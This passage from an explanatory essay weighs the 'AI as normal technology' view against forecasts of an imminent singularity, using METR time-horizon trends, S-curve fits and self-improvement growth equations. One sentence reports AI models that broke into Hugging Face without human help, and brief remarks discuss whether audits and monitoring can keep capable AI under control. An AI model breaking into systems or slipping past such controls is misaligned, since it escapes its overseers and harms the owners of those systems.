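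They argue that human limits matter as much as they do in chess in only a few real-world tasks. They therefore predict that AI will gain no meaningful lead over trained people in forecasting geopolitical events or in persuading people to act against their own interests. Elections, for example, involve a good deal of chance that no amount of thinking can remove, and in their view, teams of expert forecasters with simple software already extract nearly all the information there is.

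The forecasters see no reason for the limit on forecasting accuracy to lie exactly at the human level. "Superforecasters" beat earlier pundits, and better ways of combining predictions then beat individual superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor say this misunderstands them. They agree that forecasts will keep improving as polling and training improve, but they expect people with tools to share in the gains, because forecasting doesn't reward huge amounts of computation as chess does. Unlike most of this dispute, this disagreement can be tested by scoring forecasts. If AI systems consistently beat the best human teams, even when those teams have good tools, their essay was wrong about one of its two chosen examples.

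### What they recommend

Nobody knows which view is right, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing that uncertainty a goal in itself. They also want resilience, meaning defences throughout society that limit harm wherever it starts. For example, they would rely on spam filters, safer browsers and trained staff to counter fraudulent email, more than on AI models that refuse to write suspicious messages. They propose auditing AI systems before release and monitoring them afterwards to keep them under control. They think drastic measures to prevent superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

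Their May 2026 paper for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argues that nonproliferation, or trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading, is brittle because it depends on one chokepoint. Governments that neglect resilience now may have to resort to it later, at greater cost and with less effect.

The AI Futures Project values audits and monitoring too, but mainly while AI remains close to human level. It compares the plan to a strong password, which stops ordinary criminals but not a foreign intelligence service. Many readers take a middle position. The journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) treats whether AI is normal as a fundamental question, finds the framework useful for economics. He is unconvinced by its authors' views on safety, as they acknowledge. That position is consistent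 because slow diffusion protects jobs in hospitals and law firms but does little to contain a dangerous system inside the company that built it.

### What changed in 2026

In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main obstacles lie in institutions and the physical world, and improving the design of AI systems cannot remove them. In a footnote, they conceded that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if recursive self-improvement arrived.

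By July 2026, the concession had become a condition of the main claim. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he still maintains that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

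This narrows the disagreement. People who think the singularity is near expect such a discontinuity, so they could accept everything he says about electricity and still disagree with him about 2028. It also makes evidence from inside AI companies matter more to his argument than it did a year earlier, when he and Kapoor did not treat self-improvement as a crux.

His timescale has not changed. He told Mounk that the big effects would take decades, "not months or years". The two have also applied the framework to particular jobs, in essays listed in their newsletter's *At a glance*. In February they argued that AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. According to their earlier guide, competition in law can cancel out the gains, because when one side drafts documents faster, so does the other. In June they argued that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't, even though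 coding is the work that AI does best.

### Hanania's puzzle

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, made a related argument in November 2026. People in the AI industry often say they should be trusted because they have been right about so much. Hanania replies that they made two different predictions. The first was that AI would improve very fast, and he says they were clearly right, as AI kept doing things that skeptics had said it never would. The second was that AI would transform the world, and he asks where the economic growth, job losses and radical changes to daily life are.

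The argument is strong because it accepts that AI capability has increased greatly. If greater capability brings about transformation, an increase this large should have brought about a noticeable part of it by now. Each further increase that leaves the economy largely unchanged suggests that capability and transformation are less closely linked than forecasters assumed. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like fits this pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor write that it was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects, as he has acknowledged.

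The calm that puzzles Hanania is what we would expect if AI is a normal technology. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), historian of technology Lee Vinsel says he told fellow historians that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

One reply is that the effects may come all at once. An AI that does nine tenths of a job still needs a person for the rest, and that person limits how much gets done. Once AI can do the last tenth too, that limit disappears. Employment could therefore look ordinary until shortly before a sudden change. The AI Futures Project also expects the decisive events to happen first inside AI companies. But this reply could be used to explain away any lack of visible effects, so anyone who relies on it should say in advance what combination of high AI capability and small effects would count as evidence against it.

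Hanania's distinction does settle the smaller matter of how to treat a good record on capability. Such a record is a reason to listen to someone about capability, but it is much weaker evidence that they understand labour markets.

### Doubts about the technology itself

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They were dismayed when interest in their essay rose after GPT-5 disappointed people, because they think one product should not change anyone's mind about the diffusion of AI. Other sceptics think today's kind of AI has deep flaws. New models can prove these sceptics wrong, and have done so on several points.

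The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew up a long list of these flaws in summer 2025 and reprinted it in early 2026 in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Language models failed at counting letters, comparing decimals, following the rules of chess and solving river-crossing puzzles. They also made things up and planned badly. Marcus saw no evidence that they could outcompete human scientists in anything but menial work, and he struggled to name a field where they acted without human help.

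Later models can handle many of these examples. The mistakes with letter counts and decimals came mostly from models that answered at once, and models that reason first or run code now rarely make them. AI agents can solve the river puzzles by writing a few lines of code. The mathematical results of October 2026, on which Christiano relies, go far beyond menial work. As late as October 2025, a sceptic could still say that mathematicians used language models mainly to search the literature, and that this was different from producing new proofs. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July also acted without human help.

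Marcus's general claim has held up better than his examples. He said nobody had a principled solution to any of these problems, and that expecting all of them to be solved within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief". That deadline falls between mid-2027 and mid-2028, so he could still be right. He doesn't say AGI is impossible, and he thinks even 10 or 20 years would be little time to prepare for it.

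One of his complaints is that language models lack a stable model of the world. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has long similarly argued that a system that learns by predicting text does not learn how the physical world behaves, so making it larger won't lead to human-level intelligence. AI has progressed much further in text, code and mathematics than this argument led many people to expect. The argument remains more plausible for robots and other work in the physical world.

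#### Learning from few examples

People can grasp a new idea from one or two examples, while AI usually needs vast amounts of data. On this view, a system that can't cope with novelty can't do most jobs, because new situations come up all the time. Driving is supposedly routine work, yet driverless taxis still keep to mapped areas and call on remote staff.

The usual answer is that AI doesn't have to learn efficiently because it is fast, cheap and easy to copy. It can read every paper in a field and try thousands of approaches. This works well where a computer can judge each attempt, as in mathematics and much of programming, but less well where each attempt costs money or endangers someone.

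#### Learning on the job

Timothy B. Lee describes a related weakness in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"*. In May 2026 he gave ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an essay about a maple syrup theft that he had written in 2012 and never published. It named him as the author but couldn't explain how it had identified him. The model had picked up a tacit sense of his style during training, but its internal settings are frozen after training ends. It can keep notes in its working memory, which had been stuck at around a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for leading models. But it doesn't develop new hunches as it works, the way a human scientist does with every experiment.

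In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) proposes getting around this by paying people to record themselves doing whatever AI can't yet do, then training the next model on the recordings. That may be enough for common tasks, but it can't help a model halfway through a project on something nobody has seen before. Still, AI has produced new mathematics with its settings frozen, so discovery doesn't always require learning on the job. Proofs are unusual, though, because the whole problem can fit into working memory.

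#### Tests that are easy to grade

The third complaint is that benchmarks are poor evidence of general ability. Companies need tests that current models can partly solve and that software can grade, and most intellectual work is not like that. In spring 2025 sceptics cited ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that most people can do, because the best models scored under 5%. The best models now solve most of the puzzles, so they no longer support the sceptics' case. The general complaint is harder to dismiss, although AI has also improved quickly at the freelance jobs Christiano cites, which are closer to real work than puzzles are.

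The best evidence for the complaint comes from AI research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology in August 2026, describes an experiment by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent with six days, internet access, computing power and a $3,000 budget for using the models. The papers' human authors then reviewed the results. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 1 and 2 out of 6, both rejections.

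The two agents could do everything that someone can specify in advance. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results without help. But they dropped their most promising ideas within a day because of poor data, and neither changed its approach much after that. When their own automated reviewers found faults, the agents mostly added caveats. Both stopped with more than half the money unspent.

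Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The main runs also used Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic has since replaced. But Owen and Bye (2026) found something similar in October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They asked recent models to invent a training technique to match a human-devised one the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, though this test was also small, covering only one invention.

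A much larger experiment, in which 936 agents spent twelve weeks writing studies and reviewing one another's work on a shared server, also fits this view. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) writes that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas.

All three results concern research taste, the skill that the case for an imminent singularity most depends on. The preliminary finding that Claude Opus 5 matched human experts seems to conflict with these results, but it came from tasks that can be graded, where these sceptics would expect AI to do well. The three results describe AI in the second half of 2026 and don't show how fast its judgment is improving. AI systems have often done poorly on a first test and well a year later.

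Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, takes a view that fits this evidence in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He fully agrees that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing systems within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier, leaving good ideas as the scarce input, but won't make the models dramatically different in nature.

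### What each side expects in 2027–2029

Narayanan and Kapoor said 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 and give no probabilities, so their view is hard to score. Some entries in the table therefore follow from their arguments rather than from dated predictions they made.

| Question | Normal technology | Imminent singularity |
|---|---|---|
| Who directs AI research? | People, with a growing share of the work automated | AI that can replace the best researchers, probably from 2027 |
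| Do AI companies still need software engineers? | Yes, though the job changes a great deal | No: they would sooner lose the engineers than the AI |
| Who forecasts elections best? | Trained teams with simple tools, level with AI | AI, by a clear margin |
| What follows once AI matches top researchers? | No sudden loss of jobs elsewhere | AI that beats experts at nearly everything, perhaps within months |
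| How fast do hospitals and courts change? | At the pace of their rules and habits | Possibly much faster, if governments let AI remove the obstacles |

The technical sceptics expect that in 2028 AI will still make strange mistakes in unfamiliar situations and will still need people to tell it which research is worth doing.

Higher test scores would not favour either side, because Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to become far more capable. An uneventful 2027 outside the AI companies would not distinguish the two views either. The most informative period would be the year or two after a company automated most of its research. If hospitals, law firms and factories were still changing at about their present speed by then, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about how slowly AI spreads, even though the forecasters had been right about automating research. If AI had instead overcome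 the obstacles to adoption, Narayanan and Kapoor's whole account would fail. They have said that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale.

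## What the trend lines show and how far they can be extended

Forecasts of an imminent singularity extend a measured trend in AI capability. The trend can help estimate when AI will handle projects that take a skilled person weeks or months, but people have fitted very different curves to much the same data. Some curves reach month-long tasks in 2027, while others level off in 2026.

### The law of accelerating returns

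The best-known exponential trend in technology comes from computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and predicted that this would continue. Moore's law held for more than 50 years, according to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express. The doubling time lengthened to about two years during that period.

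Kurzweil argued that Moore's law was the latest stretch of a longer trend. He plotted how much computing power a fixed sum of money could buy from about 1900 onward and found exponential growth through five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. His explanation, the law of accelerating returns, is that people use each generation of tools to build the next. Each improvement is proportional to how good the tools already are, so the growth is exponential. He also expected the doubling times to shrink, because success attracts more money and talent.

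The standard objection to extending an exponential trend is that progress in any one technology tends to follow an S-curve and level off near a ceiling. Engineers could make vacuum tubes only so small, for example. Kurzweil agreed about single technologies, but he expected a new one to take over each time an old one reached its limit, so that the chain of S-curves would add up to an exponential.

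Growth then continues only if the next technology arrives in time. On Kurzweil's chart of computing, that happened four times in a row. Passenger aircraft got much faster until jets arrived, but no successor came in time, and today's airliners cruise at about the same speed as those of the 1960s. The chart shows that a chain of S-curves can last a century, but not that AI has such a chain ahead of it.

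### Why early data can't tell the curves apart

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, D. A quantity that starts at y₀ reaches, after a time t,

y = y₀ × 2^(t ÷ D)

The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling and starts to flatten. The constant r is the growth rate the curve would have without a ceiling, and it equals 0.69 ÷ D. The actual growth rate is r × (1 − y ÷ K), which falls linearly as y rises toward K. While y is below a tenth of K, the growth rate is still at least 90% of r.

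The table compares the two curves when both start at 1% of the ceiling.

| S-curve, as a share of its ceiling | Exponential at the same moment | S-curve's growth rate relative to the exponential's |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 10% | 11% | 90% |
| 25% | 33% | 75% |
| 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 90% | 891% | 10% |

After the S-curve has grown tenfold, it and the exponential differ by about a tenth, which ordinary measurement error can hide. At the inflection point, the S-curve is only one doubling behind the exponential. With a doubling time of seven months, it takes nearly two years to get from the second row of the table to the fourth. So a chart that shows no slowdown is compatible with either no ceiling or a ceiling ten times higher than the latest measurement.

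### How METR measures a time horizon

Most AI tests are a poor guide to this question because scores can't go above 100%, so they have to level off even if the underlying ability doesn't. METR's time horizon avoids that limit because there is always a longer task.

The method comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which uses 170 tasks in three sets. The 66 shortest, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another 97, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, take from a minute to 30 hours. The last seven are machine learning research problems that take about eight hours each. A typical nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster.

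The researchers then timed skilled people, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. They collected more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. They estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable timings. The people were new to each problem and needed more time than someone who already knew the code would, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or a freelancer.

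Each AI attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked the results. Kwa and colleagues then fitted a curve for each AI:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

In this formula t is the length of the task, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is a logistic function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. So h is the 50% time horizon. (The S-shape here describes how one AI's success depends on task length and has nothing to do with whether progress over the years is levelling off.)

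The same curve gives the horizon at 80% success, which is usually four to six times shorter than the horizon at 50%. If it is five times shorter, an AI with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. The AI usually finishes them several times faster. Its 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

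Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% success is a low bar and that the chart doesn't address reliability. He is right for anyone deciding whether to hand work over to an AI, but the choice of bar matters less for the speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon about two doublings behind the 50% horizon. At the original pace, AI therefore succeeds 80% of the time on tasks it completed half the time 14 months earlier. Nobody has good figures for 99% success, because measuring it would require many more very short tasks.

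### The doubling time

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a time horizon of two seconds. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. Across the 12 leading models of that period, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

They trust the slope more than any single model's horizon. Tasks that take people equally long vary a great deal in difficulty for AI, so a harder set of tasks would have lowered every model's horizon but left the slope much the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend by allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic timing error as large as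 the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. METR may also have given the harder tasks to its stronger programmers, a possible bias that remains untested. If so, those tasks look shorter than they really are, and the true trend is steeper than the measured one.

In January, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks, with twice as many tasks that take eight hours or more as before. The choice of tasks and starting year affects the doubling time considerably.

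| Models released from | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both columns show faster growth among recent models, but they differ mainly because the tasks changed. On the new set, the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, although none of these models had changed. The 2019 figures match partly because METR reused the old estimates for the earliest models.

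A doubling of the time horizon may also represent more progress at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling in length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI, and finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, so the trend since then includes this easier range.

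That can't explain the growth since early 2025. On the new tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November, a doubling about every 113 days. This rate rests on only two models with wide margins of error, but both horizons lie well above the easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian dispute what an equal step on the chart means, not that the horizon has grown exponentially.

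### When models outgrow the test

To estimate the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks that the AI fails. For Claude Opus 4.5, the 95% interval already ran from about three hours to twelve. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) warned that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

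A month later METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of about 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In response to the alarm that followed, Marcus pointed out that the tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% success. He was right, since Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours, well within the test's range. The chart therefore remains usable for a couple more doublings if one accepts the stricter 80% threshold.

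Longer tasks take a lot of human work to make. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human timings in the original paper. In November METR published a revised chart in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set. The top of the chart now depends more on estimates of how long people would need.

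The revised chart shows continued exponential growth on tasks that a program can score. The models were weaker on work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful.

### From five hours to a working month

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of a little over five hours in November 2025. A working month is about 167 hours, roughly 33 times as long, so reaching it would take about five doublings.

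At the original doubling time of seven months, that would take about 35 months, until October 2028. At four months, it would take about 20 months, until July 2027. At 89 days, the fastest of METR's January estimates, it would take about 15 months, until February 2027. All three projections use the same starting point and the same kind of curve, but the projected dates differ by up to 20 months depending on which past models one includes.

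A year has passed since the starting point, so we can compare the first part of these projections with what happened.

| Date | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5.3 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 7 hours | 8 hours | about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| May 2026 | 9 hours | 14 hours | about 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
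| November 2026 | 16 hours | 40 hours | 30–40 hours (estimate) |

The last entry is an estimate that Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, derived from Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. Naam reproduces it to criticise it. The method relies on a rule of thumb that about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Todd's figure presumably refers to 50% success, because Naam's comparisons imply only six to nine hours at 80%.

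The seven-month line did badly, not reaching 16 hours until November, six months after Mythos Preview. The four-month line did much better, though the margins of error are wide enough that a three-month or five-month line would also fit. A forecaster who used the older trend also underestimated progress. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* explains that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Allowing for some acceleration, the forecaster gave a median of 24 hours, with an 80% chance of less than about 40. Claude Opus 4.6 reached half the median within the first few months of the year.

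If the best models are now at about 35 hours, they are 2.3 doublings away from a working month. They would get there around August 2027 if each doubling takes four months, and around March 2028 if each takes seven. A year of data has narrowed the gap between the two dates from 15 months to seven, mostly by making the later date earlier. Succeeding at month-long tasks four times in five would take about two more doublings, which moves the dates to spring 2028 and spring or summer 2029.

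These dates apply to self-contained software tasks with a clear test of success, and how closely such tasks resemble real jobs is a separate question. The dates also leave out some of the uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) similarly extrapolates to tasks that take a working month or a working year of 2,000 hours, and repeats the fit 10,000 times with different selections of models to get a range of dates. That range accounts for chance in which models companies released, but not for errors in the tasks or the possibility that the trend will change.

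### Whether progress has accelerated

A shorter doubling time among recent models might mean that progress has sped up, or it might be noise in a small sample. An April 2026 study by Epoch AI tried to tell the two apart. It found acceleration on three of four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index built from several mathematics tests. It found no acceleration on the fourth, an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

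Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a single straight line. Another used two lines, one for models trained to reason before they answer and one for the rest. Others bent upward to different degrees, up to a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

A more flexible curve will nearly always match past data better, even if it is useless for prediction. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve to only the early data, starting with at least four or five models, and checked how well it predicted the next six months. It then added one more model and repeated the fit and the check. It also removed data points, one at a time or in small blocks, to see whether this changed which curve predicted best.

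In the pair of straight lines that did best, reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve two to three times as fast as other models. Several upward-bending curves did nearly as well on at least one measure, so the study is strong evidence that progress sped up but doesn't establish the exact shape of the trend. The shape matters a lot for extrapolation, because the straight lines predict a steady pace from here on and the curves predict further acceleration.

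On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line fit the data best. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. The three measures on which progress sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Progress may have sped up less on work that is harder to check.

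None of the study's eight curves was an S-curve, so it could not have found that progress was approaching a ceiling, though the curves made of straight lines could have shown a slowdown.

### The competing S-curve

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, looked for that ceiling in METR's data. They fitted a single S-curve to the time horizons of the 15 models that had set records up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published, which would mean that growth had already stopped accelerating.

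Their curve fitted better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 against 340, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. As they acknowledge, the comparison favours their curve because METR's line minimises proportional errors and theirs minimises errors in minutes. A curve that gave GPT-2 a horizon of five minutes instead of two seconds would be wrong by a factor of 150, but this would hardly affect a score measured in minutes, which depends almost entirely on the last few models. They also judged the curves on the same data they had used to fit them, a problem that Epoch AI's method avoids.

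Their more interesting proposal treats an AI's ability as the product of two parts, the underlying model and its training in reasoning, each following its own S-curve. In their account, the underlying models began to level off in late 2024, just as reasoning took over, and reasoning would reach its inflection point around 6 June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flattens.

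They support this with a theorem about any fixed number of S-curves multiplied together, with evenly spaced inflection points. If there are five curves, all five grow exponentially at first, and their growth rates add up because the curves are multiplied. Each time one matures, overall growth loses about a fifth of its original rate, and growth stops when the last one matures. Over much of that period, the product can look roughly exponential to someone who doesn't know how many curves there are.

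The theorem is correct, but it assumes that no new technologies are added along the way. It also implies that the growth rate can only fall, whereas Epoch AI found that it rose when reasoning models appeared. A rise requires a new technology that starts from nothing partway through, as reasoning does in the model Ge and colleagues fitted to the data. If new technologies can be added, the theorem shows only that exponential progress needs a supply of new breakthroughs. Kurzweil would agree, since he built his law on the same idea. The disagreement is about whether the supply will last, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the data cannot show whether it will.

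Later models have not fit the specific curves well. The single S-curve passed its halfway point in June 2025, when the best horizons were around an hour and a half, which implies a ceiling of only three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in the same month as the last model in the data and scored nearly five hours on the same tasks. Mythos Preview then reached about 16 hours. The two-part forecast didn't predict a plateau until July 2026, so it needs a later test. By May the best horizons were already above the seven-month exponential it was supposed to follow, and METR's revised chart in November shows no plateau on tasks that a program can mark. A levelling-off in mid-2026 now looks very unlikely.

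The general hypothesis has not been ruled out. The paper's stated aim is to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are, and it treats continued exponential growth as plausible. The hypothesis also allows for another advance on the scale of reasoning, if companies have made one since the paper was published. But if every new record can be explained by adding another S-curve, the hypothesis can't be used to predict when the records will stop. It would become testable if its defenders said in advance what counts as a breakthrough.

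METR doesn't fit S-curves because, with data only from the left side of the curve, a small change in the measurements can move the estimated ceiling enormously. The three-to-four-hour ceiling, which the next record-setting model broke, is an example. But the same problem limits what METR can conclude. If the real ceiling were 160 hours, time horizons would still be growing at 90% of the exponential rate when they reached 16 hours, and the chart's margins of error are too wide to show the difference.

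### What a trend supports without a known cause

The horizon grew from two seconds to 16 hours in about seven years, which is almost 15 doublings. Nobody can fully explain this growth, but a pattern that has lasted so long is itself evidence that it will continue. Reaching a working month would take two or three more doublings, far fewer than have already occurred. Someone who expects the growth to stop before then should be able to say what will stop it. Going from 35 hours to a working year would take nearly six more doublings, which is two years at the recent pace and over three at the original one. That is long enough for companies to change how they train models, or for investors to lose patience.

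How long the faster pace will last depends on its cause. Epoch AI notes that within a few months in 2024, companies used more reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for correct answers) and gave models more computing power while answering, and models began to write out their reasoning. If the faster pace comes from reinforcement learning growing from a small share of the budget, progress should slow once that share is large, because spending on it can then grow only as fast as the total budget. If it comes from AI helping with AI research, progress could speed up further. If it comes mainly from rising investment, it will last as long as investment keeps rising.

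Moore's law illustrates the last possibility. Chip companies planned around it and spent what was needed to keep to the schedule, which helped make the prediction true. METR's chart may now have a similar effect. The Indian Express describes companies competing over their time horizons and spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips in the hope of keeping the line going up. A trend that relies on confidence can be steady for years and then break quickly, for reasons that earlier points on the chart would not reveal.

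The trend also can't show that a particular horizon is enough to replace a researcher, because METR's tasks come with instructions and a definition of success. And an exponential trend never reaches infinity. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold every year. That may be too fast for many institutions to keep up with, but an intelligence explosion requires the doubling times to keep getting shorter.

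## When self-improvement runs away and when it fades

Self-improvement runs away if each gain in AI speeds up research by more than enough to offset the added difficulty of the next gain. Otherwise it fades. A short equation describes both outcomes, and much of the technical dispute about an intelligence explosion is over the size of one number in it.

### The growth equation

Let A be the capability of AI, and suppose that the rate at which it grows depends on how large it already is:

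dA/dt = k × A^r

The constant k sets the pace, and the exponent r sets the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, it grows 2^r times as fast, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

At r = 1 the two effects cancel, every doubling takes the same time, and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, but if r is above 1, each is shorter than the last by a constant proportion, so infinitely many fit into a finite time, just as 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 2. This is hyperbolic growth, and the date on which the formula reaches infinity is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The table is based on a first doubling of 12 months.

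| r | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Thousandfold growth after | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 42 months | 242 months | never |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 120 months | never |
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 70 months | 93 months |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 40 months | 41 months |

With r = 1.2, capability doubles five times in the first 46 months, compared with almost four times under exponential growth. Someone with rough measurements could easily miss the difference. With r = 1.5, capability becomes infinite only five or six weeks after it has grown a thousandfold.

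The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he argues that some factor the equation leaves out must limit growth by the date when the equation reaches infinity. The equation can still be useful if it fits well over a large range of capability before that happens.

### Where the exponent comes from

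Most recent models derive r from a theory of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the state of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress if they work on the same ideas or get in each other's way, so Jones took λ to be at most 1. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

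With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β, which is below 1, so progress fades. Technology has nonetheless kept growing exponentially. Jones's explanation is that better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

AI could supply them much faster. Suppose that AI does all the research and that A measures how efficiently its software uses computing power. The amount of research labour is then L = C × A, where C is the available computing power. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

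dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, r = 1 + λ − β, and growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. Suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, so r is 1.2. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, who do 2^0.7, or 1.62, times as much useful research. But each further percentage gain is 2^0.5, or 1.41, times as hard. Progress therefore speeds up by a factor of 1.15, and the next doubling takes 87% as long as the last. If β were 0.9, r would be 0.8 and the next doubling would take 15% longer than the last.

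This calculation holds computing power fixed because new chips and factories take years, while a company can use better software almost at once. If companies also keep buying chips, progress is faster than the equation predicts.

The model describes a growing workforce, whereas Good had in mind machines that become more intelligent. Ord calls the model's version a labour explosion and considers it something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. The real r isn't necessarily higher, though, because nobody knows how much research a more intelligent AI does compared with a larger number of ordinary ones, and intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency.

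### Estimates of the returns to research

Several groups also use r for a different quantity, λ ÷ β. This ratio crosses 1 at the same point as Ord's exponent, but a λ of 0.7 and a β of 0.5 give a ratio of 1.4 and an exponent of 1.2. The ratio measures the returns to research. If it is 2, doubling the research effort eventually quadruples the software's efficiency.

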